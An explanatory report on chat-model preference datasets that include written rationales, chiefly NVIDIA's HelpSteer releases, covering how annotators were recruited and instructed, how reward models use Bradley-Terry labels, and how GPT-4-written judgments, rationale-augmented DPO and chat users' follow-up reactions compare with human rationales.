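# Human feedback datasets with written rationales for chat responses

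## Why annotators are asked to write down their reasons

Companies that build chat models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on people's judgments of their responses. Usually a paid or volunteer annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the label together form a preference pair. A few datasets also include a rationale, which is one to ten sentences of free text explaining the annotator's judgment. The chipmaker NVIDIA released the fullest open examples, HelpSteer2-Preference in 2024 and HelpSteer3 in 2025. Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on training with human feedback, counts the HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data for language models.

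### A list that starts from D

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) reprint part of their annotator guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, including a worked example. Its prompt is a request for four actions that can increase the emission of oxygen, with the condition that "Item markers must be lower case letters starting from D." Both responses explain each item at some length, but the headings alone show most of the difference between them.

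| Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|
| d. Planting trees | D. Photosynthesis |
| e. Growing algae | E. Respiration |
| f. Creating green spaces | F. Exercise |
| g. Promoting indoor plants | G. Forestation |

The annotator rated Response 1 "much better", the strongest of three grades. In the justification, the annotator objects that Response 2 starts at the right letter but in capitals, has "incorrect facts about respiration", and is not coherent as an answer to the prompt. The objection about respiration is sound, because Response 2 correctly says that respiration consumes oxygen, then recommends more of it as a way to release oxygen. The item on exercise, which the annotator doesn't mention, rests on the same mistake.

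A reader could not work out these objections from the label alone. Under the guidelines, annotators should choose "much better" when only one answer is correct, or when only one follows all the instructions. Either the capitals or the biology might therefore have been enough to justify the label.

### From a label to a training signal

Developers collect such judgments because much of what makes a chat response good has no automatic test. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story. A program can check the answer to a sum, but not a story's creativity, pace or plot, because these have no correct value. People can tell a good story from a dull one, and Lambert points out that they find this far easier than writing a good one.

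Annotators can't read every response a chat model produces in training, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them by predicting which responses people would judge better. The common design, which Lambert lays out step by step in *Lecture 2*, adds a small layer to the end of a language model. This layer outputs one number for each response, called the reward.

To connect rewards with labels, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength $p$, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so the reward $r$ stands for the logarithm of the strength, and the formula becomes

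$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters: rewards of 4 and 3 give the same probability as rewards of 101 and 100.

Suppose that, early in training, a reward model gives the lower-case oxygen list a reward of 0.2 and the capitalised list 0.5. The difference is −0.3, so the formula gives a probability of about 43% that people prefer the lower-case list. Because the annotator did prefer it, training adjusts the model to raise that probability by increasing the lower-case list's reward relative to the capitalised list's. The same process is repeated for thousands of other pairs.

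The resulting percentages can be checked against people's actual choices. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an Anthropic paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the gap between two rewards with how often people preferred the higher-scoring response. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the formula very closely, while those also trained on harmfulness comparisons were slightly under-confident.

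The reward model is then used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The chat model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. This trains the chat model toward any pattern the reward model has learned from the labels, including mistaken ones. Bai and colleagues saw significant failures once RLHF drove the rewards well above the range in which they had checked the percentages.

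### What the label leaves out

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that when an annotator marks a response down for correctness, the score alone doesn't show where the mistake is, and the response may be thousands of words long.

Labels can also hide how much a fault matters. Another example in the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines pairs two short, acceptable answers on the benefits of renewable energy. The label is "better", but the justification is lukewarm: "One could consider @Response 1 the better response", because it includes more about the transition to renewables. For the Anthropic data, Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred a response, but left out the weakest preferences and counted every remaining comparison equally. Under that scheme, the renewable-energy pair and the oxygen pair would carry the same label. A finer scale recovers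 some of the difference without any text, so this is probably the weakest reason for making people write.

Written rationales seem harder to replace when it is unclear what the annotator noticed. Anthropic's crowdworkers were told to reward honest responses, but the researchers did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred responses with broken links. The label is the same whether a worker tried the link and forgave it or never clicked it. A rationale that praised the response for citing its sources would show that the worker had not checked the link. If the rationale did not mention the link, readers still would not know whether the worker had checked it. In the oxygen example, the writer may have left out an objection to exercise because they overlooked the item, or only because two serious faults seemed enough.

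With enough labels, a reward model might still learn annotators' reasons without written rationales. It trains on thousands of pairs, some of which will differ mainly in format and others mainly in their facts, so it can in principle work out from the labels alone how much each kind of fault counts against a response. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward modelling similarly. The reward represents whatever aspects of a response the annotator was using, and the model has to infer it from many comparisons.

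Annotators could label more pairs in the time it takes to write a paragraph explaining their choice. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes written critiques as "Richer signal, harder collection" and adds that developers make little use of them. The method in *EnGRICH* (2026) assumes that, because of the cost, only a small fraction of the training data will ever have human-written text.

### Ratings, comparisons and two kinds of text

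Annotators can record a judgment in several forms, and the form affects what a model can learn from it. In the table below, the comparison and the justification come from the oxygen example, while the rating and the feedback are hypothetical.

| Form | What the annotator judges | What the dataset records | For the oxygen lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | One response | A number on a fixed scale | A low score for the correctness of Response 2 |
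| Comparison | Two responses | Which is better, sometimes by how much | Response 1 is much better |
| Justification | Two responses | Free text on why one is better | Response 2 has capitals and false facts about respiration |
| Feedback | One response | Free text on its strengths and faults | Response 2 is right about forestation but wrong about exercise |

Two responses may both get a 3 for helpfulness even though one is preferable, so separate ratings can't replace a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the HelpSteer2 pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

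Justifications and feedback differ in length as well as in scope. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked for justifications of one or two sentences, or 10 to 50 words. Feedback in HelpSteer3 is two to ten sentences long, or 50 to 250 words, and has to open with a set phrase that grades the response on a scale from "not" to "perfectly" helpful. The justification in the oxygen example likewise opens by restating that Response 1 is much better. Part of each text therefore only repeats the label, and anyone who finds that the text improves a reward model has to check that the improvement does not come from this part alone.

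### Where the text can go

The reward model described so far is a scalar reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training needs only a label showing which of two responses should get the higher reward, so there is no obvious place for a justification.

A generative reward model writes a critique of the responses before it gives its verdict. (This report calls a model's reasons a critique and a person's reasons a rationale.) The simplest version is an LLM judge, an ordinary language model prompted to compare two responses, explain itself and then name the winner. Developers can go further with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example texts. Here the examples are annotators' rationales, so the model learns to write critiques directly from them.

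Written reasons may also help check whether a model reached its verdict by sound reasoning. A generative reward model that guesses between two responses will be right about half the time. In the oxygen example, it could pick Response 1 for being shorter, without mentioning capitals or respiration. An outcome reward, which depends only on whether the verdict matches the label, would still give it full reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on the label alone leaves generative reward models prone to correct guesses without sound critiques. To address this, the paper adds a process reward, a training signal for the quality of the reasoning, based on how similar the model's critique is to a person's.

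### Before the HelpSteer data

Early work mostly kept labels and reasons apart. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write sample responses and compare model outputs for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Soon afterwards, Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues. It was the first open preference dataset for general chat with human annotators, and it held more than 160,000 labeled pairs but no reasons. Researchers who wanted reasons collected them on narrower tasks. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had people write down flaws in short summaries. One critique objected that a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the setting is a video game. The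 researchers also trained models to write similar critiques, and people who were given these found about 50% more flaws. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) collected feedback on summaries of Reddit posts, arguing that a comparison "only conveys limited information about human preferences". For each of 5,000 training posts, an annotator compared two summaries and wrote feedback on the most important shortcoming of a third.

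Scheurer and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the third summary to follow the feedback, and fine-tuned a model on the best rewrites. Separately, they used a reward model trained on comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries. The two methods together beat either one alone, and human evaluators preferred the combined system's summaries to good human-written ones about 50.8% of the time, effectively a tie. This is encouraging for collecting both text and labels, but the text and labels here concerned different summaries, and the text was used to improve summaries rather than to train the reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reasons for a judgment add anything to the judgment itself.

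HelpSteer2-Preference made it possible to test more directly whether written justifications add information that preference labels lack. Wang and colleagues believe it is the first open dataset for general chat with human-written justifications, and each justification accompanies a label for the same pair of responses. A developer can therefore train one reward model on the labels and another on the justifications, using the same prompts and responses, and see which better predicts what people prefer.

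## How the human-written datasets were collected

NVIDIA's first two HelpSteer releases contained only numerical ratings. The third was HelpSteer2-Preference. By the fourth, HelpSteer3, each annotator who compared two responses also wrote three short texts about them. NVIDIA's documentation explains most of the decisions made across these releases, but it is better evidence of what annotators were supposed to do than of what they did.

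### From ratings to written reasons

In 2023, HelpSteer's annotators rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Only one annotator rated each response, and the ratings were noisy. HelpSteer2-Preference notes that reward models trained on such data struggle to separate responses of similar quality.

Wang, Dong and colleagues report in *HelpSteer2* (2024) that early trials showed how much the training depends on agreement between annotators. They therefore had at least three people rate each response, and added two more when the first three were more than two points apart on helpfulness. They also cut the number of responses per prompt from four to two, to lighten the annotators' mental load, and had each annotator rate the two consecutively, since someone who has just read a good response can better judge how bad a weak one is.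 HelpSteer's prompts had been business tasks such as summarising a document, whereas more than 95% of HelpSteer2's came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their conversations with ChatGPT.

The HelpSteer2 annotators also compared the two responses to each prompt while rating them, and wrote down why they preferred one. NVIDIA did not publish these comparisons at first because the team lacked the resources to run experiments showing their value. It released them four months later as HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues say the justifications are meant to make the data easier to interpret.

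HelpSteer3 (2025) made written feedback its main product. Wang and colleagues wanted to train one model to point out the faults in a response and another to fix them, and neither could be trained on scores alone. Annotators therefore wrote feedback on every response, and a separate group edited some of the responses based on that feedback. The same project produced comparisons with short justifications, which NVIDIA released as HelpSteer3-Preference.

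| Dataset | Size | Human-written text | Average length | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (2023) | About 10,000 prompts, 4 responses each | None | – | 200; 1 per response |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 10,681 prompts, 2 responses each | None | – | About 1,000, all in the US; 3 to 5 per response |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 9,125 pairs | Justifications | 483 characters | 3 to 5 per pair, from the HelpSteer2 project |
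| HelpSteer3, feedback (2025) | 81,642 responses | Feedback | 438 characters | Over 7,000, including editors; 3 to 5 per response |
| HelpSteer3, edits (2025) | 14,461 responses | Edited responses | 1,813 characters | A separate group from the feedback writers |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs | Justifications | 215 characters | Over 6,400; 3 to 5 per pair |

HelpSteer3's justifications are less than half as long as HelpSteer2-Preference's because its guidelines limited them to a sentence or two. Annotators still wrote more per pair, averaging about 1,090 characters for the feedback on both responses and the justification combined. About four-fifths of that is feedback.

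### One item from prompt to label

NVIDIA's public description of the dataset, *HelpSteer 3*, includes a complete item on JavaScript. A user asks for a program that scrambles a sentence by reversing the order of the words, reversing the letters in each word, and inserting the first letter of each word between each pair of letters. People wrote this prompt and all the judgments, and models wrote the responses.

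HelpSteer3's coding and multilingual prompts are from ShareGPT. Its general and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) prompts are from WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. WildChat runs to April 2024, a year later than ShareGPT, and using it reduced the overlap with HelpSteer2. The prompts are real requests, but not a random sample. Wang and colleagues used software to sort the WildChat prompts into about 4,400 topics and had a language model score each prompt's complexity. They sampled evenly across the topics and added extra complex prompts. They also dropped very short messages, most of which were greetings. HelpSteer3 therefore probably contains more hard and unusual requests than ordinary use would produce.

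Two models from a pool of 17 then answered each prompt. The pool ranged from small models such as Google's Gemma 2B to much larger ones such as Mistral Large 2, and the larger models answered more often. Earlier releases had less variety. A single NVIDIA model wrote all of HelpSteer's responses. In HelpSteer2, about 86% of the responses came from NVIDIA's own models, 8% from an outside model, and 6% from people.

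The two JavaScript programs return different results for the word "cat". Both reverse it to "tac". Response 1 then inserts a letter into each gap and returns "ttatc". Response 2 skips this step and returns "tac", although its explanation includes a section headed "Encryption". Response 1 may also be wrong. It inserts t, the first letter of the reversed word, but the user may have meant c, the first letter of the original word, which would give "tcacc".

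This conversation has only one turn, but many in the dataset are longer. Where ChatGPT had already replied, NVIDIA discarded its replies and had models from the pool write new ones. NVIDIA left the user's messages unchanged, so they sometimes refer to text that is no longer there. In another example, a user asks for a small fix to a line of Python that begins "tasks_B =". No such line appears in the rewritten conversation, presumably because it was in one of the discarded ChatGPT replies. Response 2 gives only the corrected line, while Response 1 makes the equivalent change to the program in the rewritten conversation and prints all of it. All three annotators preferred Response 1, and two faulted Response 2 for offering only one line. Their judgment is reasonable because they saw only the rewritten conversation, but the original user might well have disagreed.

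Before annotation, NVIDIA filtered out unsafe prompts and responses, such as those with profanity, stereotypes or illegal activities. Annotators skipped any that remained. Wang and colleagues give the full list of reasons to skip a task, which includes personal data, requests for song lyrics, questions about events after July 2024, and requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. Annotators were told to skip unsafe requests whatever the user's motive, including a novelist's question about how a hero could build a makeshift bomb. These exclusions limit the harm the data could do, but they also mean it contains almost no human reasons for preferring one piece of medical advice to another, or for refusing a dangerous request.

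### Two texts from the same annotator

Each annotator rated both responses on the same five qualities as in HelpSteer and ticked boxes for specific faults, such as repetition or missing information, before writing a rationale.

The feedback covered one response in up to 250 words, and the justification compared the two responses in up to 50 words. Both had to open with a set phrase. Annotators could look at both responses before finishing their feedback on one, but they could not mention the other in that feedback. Wang and colleagues say that seeing both prevents overly harsh feedback on minor faults. In both texts, annotators were to avoid lists, vague statements, phrases such as "I think that", and links to pages they had used for fact-checking.

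The JavaScript item shows how much more detail the longer format allows. All three annotators preferred Response 1, but one called it slightly better, one better and one much better. Their justifications explain little. One annotator wrote that Response 2 "missed a part in the requirement of the prompt", without saying which part. In the longer feedback, two of the three texts on Response 2 mention that it never inserts the extra letters.

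In their written feedback, the annotators also disagree about Response 1. One considers the code wrong because it inserts the first letter of the reversed word. Another calls it fully correct and adds that the prompt could mean either letter. The three grades may therefore differ at least partly because the prompt is ambiguous, although the labels alone could make the difference look like carelessness.

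### What annotators should put first

The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines rank instruction following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. When these conflict, the higher-ranked one should take priority.

Instruction following includes meeting requirements that a prompt only implies. If a user wants a plan for a five-day surfing trip to Portugal, annotators should check that the response is an itinerary, lasts five days, stays in Portugal and includes a lot of surfing. Providing a table the user asked for also counts as instruction following, but an unrequested table that makes a response easier to read counts as formatting. For correctness, annotators should prefer a response that challenges a false premise, or admits uncertainty when there is no definite answer. Clarity comes last, and irrelevant detail counts against it.

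For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues changed the list to overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence, verbosity and complexity. The new list keeps much of the old order, because correctness covers instruction following and then factual accuracy, while coherence covers clarity and formatting. Verbosity and complexity should be used only to break ties.

Under the new guidelines, annotators should also consider how much the mistakes matter, rather than how many there are. In the worked example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other names England but gets both details right. Annotators should prefer the first response, even though it has more mistakes, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner.

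Both sets of guidelines have the same grades of preference, but HelpSteer3 ties each grade to the ratings for helpfulness.

| Grade | Main rule in HelpSteer2-Preference | Helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | The difference is minor or a matter of taste, and the responses are equal on instructions and correctness | At most 1 point apart |
| Better | One is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate | 1 or 2 points apart |
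| Much better | Only one is correct, or only one follows the instructions | At least 2 points apart |
| Neither is valid | Neither follows the instructions or gives a correct answer | Both rated 1 or 2 out of 5 |

The last grade is for cases where picking a winner would be pointless. One example is a question about the time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The responses give 8 pm and 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time.

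Tying grades to ratings should make annotators more consistent, but it also makes the comparison less useful as separate evidence. HelpSteer2-Preference, which did not use the numerical rule, reports a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. A similar correlation in HelpSteer3 would partly show that annotators had followed instructions.

### Why NVIDIA chose this design

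#### Ratings or comparisons

NVIDIA collected both ratings and comparisons because they suit different kinds of reward model. Some models learn to predict a rating, while Bradley-Terry models need to know which of two responses won. Developers can convert ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated response as the winner, but Wang and colleagues got poor results from this in early experiments. They suspect that people approach the two tasks with different expectations. They also cite survey research in which forced ranking separated options more clearly than ratings did. Collecting both avoids having to choose between ratings and comparisons, but each annotator has to do more work per pair.

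#### No option for a tie

Annotators could not rate two responses as equally good, because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal ratings and make annotators look harder for small differences. If two responses really are equal, the guidelines tell annotators to choose the shorter one. A label of "slightly better" can therefore mean either that the annotator saw a small difference in quality or that they saw none and chose the shorter response.

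HelpSteer2-Preference made annotators pick one response in each pair, but 22% of pairs still ended in a tie, with an average score of zero across several annotators. The team left these pairs out of training. A few annotators wrote in their justifications that the two responses were equally good, a judgment they could not record in the score.

#### Crowdworkers or specialists

NVIDIA did not expect its HelpSteer2 annotators to know programming or foreign languages, so it removed coding and non-English prompts. HelpSteer3 included both and used annotators qualified to judge them. STEM annotators needed a relevant degree, coding annotators needed software engineering experience, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language. The coding prompts cover 14 programming languages, most commonly Python, and the multilingual prompts cover 13 natural languages, most commonly Chinese.

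Scale AI recruited the annotators for the general, STEM and coding work, and Translated recruited those for the multilingual work. Of the general annotators, 57% were in the US and 17% in the UK. The largest groups of coding annotators were in the US (25%), India (20%) and Egypt (15%).

Wang and colleagues argue that earlier datasets such as HH-RLHF suffered because they relied on crowdworkers or volunteers with limited quality control, and that harder tasks need experts. They knew of no evidence comparing language models acting as experts with real experts, so they point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, despite having the strongest models. This suggests the companies expected expert judgments to be worth the money, but it is weaker support for collecting rationales, because the companies may have wanted only the labels.

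#### Free or templated text

In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators could write their justifications more or less as they liked. Most justifications stated the annotator's preference in the first sentence, many repeated it at the end, and 7.6% never clearly stated it. Wang and colleagues wanted a uniform format so that software could find the preference. They considered having a language model rewrite the justifications that didn't state a clear preference, but left them out because the rewrites might have contained made-up content.

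HelpSteer3's fixed openings avoid this loss. The ban on links also keeps the texts tidy, but it removes the clearest sign that an annotator checked a fact, so readers can't tell whether an annotator who called a claim false looked it up or guessed.

#### English feedback on other languages

Annotators wrote all their feedback in English, even on responses in Korean or Polish. This makes the texts easier to compare and to train on, but a clumsy phrase may be harder to explain in another language than in its own. Feedback on multilingual responses averages 339 characters, compared with 438 for the whole dataset, and multilingual justifications are also shorter. Wang and colleagues attribute the shorter feedback to simpler prompts that need less fact-checking. Writing in a second language or the change of contractor could also explain it, and the averages are not enough to distinguish between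 these explanations.

The guidelines also assume that users read English. If a response to a Chinese prompt is in English, annotators should take 2 points off its coherence rating, or 4 points if it is in Japanese.

#### Web search but no language models

Annotators could use a search engine to check facts, but they could not use language models, and both contractors took steps to enforce the ban. Copying judgments from a chatbot would have defeated the purpose of paying people for them. Copied text could also have caused legal trouble, because providers such as OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models.

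#### A permissive licence

NVIDIA released all the HelpSteer datasets under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that allows commercial use as long as users credit the source. To make commercial use possible, NVIDIA threw out ChatGPT's replies and chose models whose licences allow such use, with a special agreement for two of Mistral's models. This is also one reason why people, rather than GPT-4, judged the responses.

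The main drawback is that the responses come from models that were popular in August 2024 and that NVIDIA was free to use, so annotators mostly describe the faults of models that are now old. The prompts are also dated. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users have since begun to make more complex requests than those in ShareGPT and WildChat.

### Missing costs and broken rules

NVIDIA's papers on HelpSteer3 do not give the cost per item or the amount annotators earned. Scale AI based pay on project, skill and local living costs, and Translated paid its annotators at least their local minimum wage.

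With three annotators per pair and at least 110 words from each, the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference would have required more than 13 million words, which gives some idea of the expense. No price is available, so outsiders can't work out how many extra labels the same money would have bought. NVIDIA skipped prompts that called for more than 2,000 words because longer responses would have taken more effort than its contracts covered.

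The published guidelines are good evidence of what NVIDIA wanted, but annotators may also have learned from other sources. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues worked with Scale AI during the project to settle questions such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators gave mostly firm verdicts, while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to make stronger judgments, although they add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. If they are right about the training, the strength of the recorded preferences partly reflects the contractor's influence rather than the annotators' own opinions.

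Annotators also broke some of the rules. In the JavaScript item, one annotator wrote that the program in Response 1 does not reverse the words, reverse the letters or enforce a 20-word limit, but it does all three. The annotator may have misread the code, hurried, or used a language model despite the ban. NVIDIA filtered the feedback by comparing how helpful different annotators found the response, which can't catch a false reason behind a plausible rating. One bad text doesn't show how common such errors are, but NVIDIA chose this item to introduce the dataset, so the error evidently got past several people.

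Wang and colleagues report that the edits went wrong more often. Early in the project, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. For example, one prompt was just "Tourism marriage", and the response was a long list of facts about weddings abroad. An annotator had objected that a point about "unique experiences" was unnecessary. One editor deleted only that point. Another also removed a point about local economies and added unrequested advice on prices and paperwork.

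The researchers inspected such disagreements and found that the feedback writers were right more often than the editors. They think this is because editors had a reason to overlook serious faults, which would take longer to fix, while feedback writers did not. This is mildly reassuring about the feedback, but the check was informal and the researchers don't say how many cases they inspected.

Texts that follow every rule may still not be useful for training, and only experiments can show whether they are. In NVIDIA's examples, one justification for the Python item is 65 words long, over the 50-word limit, but explains exactly what the annotator thought Response 2 lacked. Another, for the JavaScript item, is 24 words long and has the required opening, but it praises Response 1 for "providing a complete solution for encrypting a string", which an annotator could write about almost any winning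 response to that prompt.

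## Rationales from language models, chat users and public panels

A language model can write in seconds a rationale that would take a person several minutes. Developers who can't hire thousands of annotators therefore often have a model judge the responses and explain its judgments.

### GPT-4 as the annotator

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected rationales from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This produced just over a million scores, each with a short rationale. In a separate step, GPT-4 acted as a tutor and wrote a critique of each response, explaining how to improve it. The critiques averaged 143 tokens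 (roughly 100 words).

GPT-4 had to give its reasons before its score, whereas NVIDIA's annotators rated the responses first and explained their ratings afterwards. GPT-4's rationale can therefore shape its score, while an annotator may have settled on a rating before putting any reasons into words. This is a point in favour of the machine-written rationales, although it doesn't prove that the reasons GPT-4 wrote down decided its score.

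UltraFeedback covers about three times as many responses as the feedback in HelpSteer3, which took more than 7,000 people. Its scores also help predict which responses people prefer. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on the scores alone, and across four datasets of human judgments it picked the preferred response 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 60.1% for the best earlier open model with results on all four. Adding human-labelled data raised the average to 71.0%, but some of that data came from the same sources as the tests. On the one test source kept out of training, the human labels made almost no difference (65.1% against 65.2%). Neither reward model was trained on GPT-4's written feedback, so their accuracy is no evidence that the written feedback is useful.

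Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of three students on 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, while the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. Random guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 matched the students' majority verdict more often, in 68.6% of cases. On ordinary comparisons, then, GPT-4 could replace a student about as well as another student could. However, NVIDIA hired specialists for its harder prompts, and the experiment did not compare the reasons behind the verdicts.

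### Objections to machine judgments

A reward model trained to copy GPT-4's judgments will also copy its mistakes. Cui and colleagues found that on coding, maths and logic questions, GPT-4 judged the team's own chat model the loser more often than the students did. An expert then worked out the correct answers to this small set of questions, and the results closely matched the students' judgments. On one set of response pairs from other prompts, the team's model won 46.3% of the time with people as judges, 61.0% with GPT-4 and 73.5% with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

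Some of the errors are systematic. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *WildFeedback* that language models tend to favour longer responses and their own. Self-preference could affect UltraFeedback because GPT-4, the grader, is also one of the 17 models that supplied responses. If every model was equally likely to be chosen, GPT-4 graded one of its own responses on nearly a quarter of the prompts.

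The order of the responses can also sway a judge. Wang and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4 and Claude showed a position bias of 25% to 75%. The annotators of HelpSteer2-Preference chose the second response only 5.1 percentage points more often than the first, and that may be because stronger models wrote it more often. People seem much less prone to this bias, though the studies probably measured it differently.

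A company that trains a reward model on GPT-4's scores may also be breaking OpenAI's ban on developing competing models. NVIDIA avoided the same legal risk by not letting its annotators use chatbots. Using an open model as the judge avoids OpenAI's terms, though that model's licence may still restrict commercial use.

### When GPT-4 also sets the test

Bias in machine judgments is harder to notice when the benchmark has the same bias. RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. NVIDIA's best model, trained on the HelpSteer2 data, topped the overall ranking in October 2024, but on the hardest chat questions it scored 85.7%, behind Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B at 91.4%. Wang and colleagues split these questions by who had decided the right answers.

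| Question set | Who decided the right answers | NVIDIA's model | Skywork's model | Skywork's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, manual | People | 76.1% | 78.3% | 2.2 points |
| LLMBar, neighbor | People | 88.8% | 89.6% | 0.8 |
| LLMBar, natural | People | 95.0% | 96.0% | 1.0 |
| LLMBar, GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0% | 97.8% | 10.8 |
| LLMBar, GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3% | 91.5% | 19.2 |
| MT-Bench, hard | GPT-4 | 75.7% | 86.5% | 10.8 |

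Skywork lists a dataset with GPT-4 judgments among its training data. Wang and colleagues infer that Skywork's model partly learned to predict GPT-4's judgments, and that it predicts people's judgments about as well as their own model does.

This reading favours NVIDIA's own model, and the question sets differ in more than who labelled them. But the lead is more than 10 points on every set with GPT-4's answers and never above 2.2 points on sets with human answers. Having people relabel the GPT-4 sets would settle whether the reading is right. Until then, a high score on a benchmark with machine-made answers is weak evidence that machine judgments can replace human ones.

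### Adding reasons to existing labels

Developers can also keep the labels they have and ask a model only for the reasons. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, did this and measured whether the extra text improved the resulting chat model. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In place of a reward, DPO uses how much more likely the model has become to write a response than it was before training:

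$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the starting model, and $\beta$ is a constant. Just and colleagues put these rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula as usual, then added a term for the text $t$ of the rationale:

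$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big) - \gamma \log \pi(t \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

The first term falls as the model favours the winning response $y_w$ more strongly over the losing response $y_l$. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the rationale when asked why $y_w$ is better. The second term trains the model only to explain preferences, so it can improve the model's answers only if that skill carries over to answering prompts.

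In the main experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote the rationales and then trained on them. Each run used up to 12,000 pairs from either the UltraFeedback or Orca dataset, and GPT-4o judged the results. On Orca, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to beat the starting model 60% of the time. With rationales, 3,000 pairs were enough, and the win rate eventually passed 66%. In direct comparisons, the model trained with rationales beat the one trained without them more than 60% of the time on both datasets.

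The Orca responses also became less than a fifth as long. LLM judges tend to favour long responses, so a bias toward length can't explain the wins. Just and colleagues noticed that responses shrank when the rationales praised conciseness, and that general rationales, about qualities such as clarity and directness, worked faster than detailed ones about the particular responses. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a few style lessons repeated thousands of times, some of which a short written instruction might also teach.

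Just and colleagues also trained models on bad rationales. A model trained on shuffled rationales, each describing the wrong pair, won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the correct ones. A model trained on rationales with reversed meanings won 10%. The content of rationales therefore matters, although these results mainly show that false or irrelevant ones make a model much worse.

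Their theoretical argument is less convincing. It shows that rationales can reduce the number of examples a model needs, provided they are informative about the label and contain little else. But it applies to a model that reads the rationale before predicting the label, a trivial task if the rationale names the winner. In the experiments, the model is given the label and has to produce the rationale.

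Language models wrote all the rationales in this study. In the UltraFeedback runs, GPT-4 also supplied the preference labels, and a small model wrote the reasons for them. Just and colleagues accept that human rationales could be high-quality but avoided them because of the cost. Their results show that explanatory text can help, but they don't show whether a person's actual reasons would help more than a plausible guess at them.

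### What chat users say next

Chat users often react to a response in their next message by thanking the model, correcting a fact or asking for a shorter version. These reactions already exist, and they come from the person who knows what the question meant, whereas annotators have to guess, as the three who judged the Python fix in HelpSteer3 did.

Shi and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, searched for such reactions in WildChat, which also supplied many of HelpSteer3's prompts. They gave GPT-4 nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision, and had it classify the users' messages in 148,715 conversations. About 12.8% of the conversations contained at least one of these signs, with dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447. The researchers measured GPT-4's agreement with human experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for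 chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.69 for satisfaction but only 0.50 for dissatisfaction, on which the dataset mainly relies.

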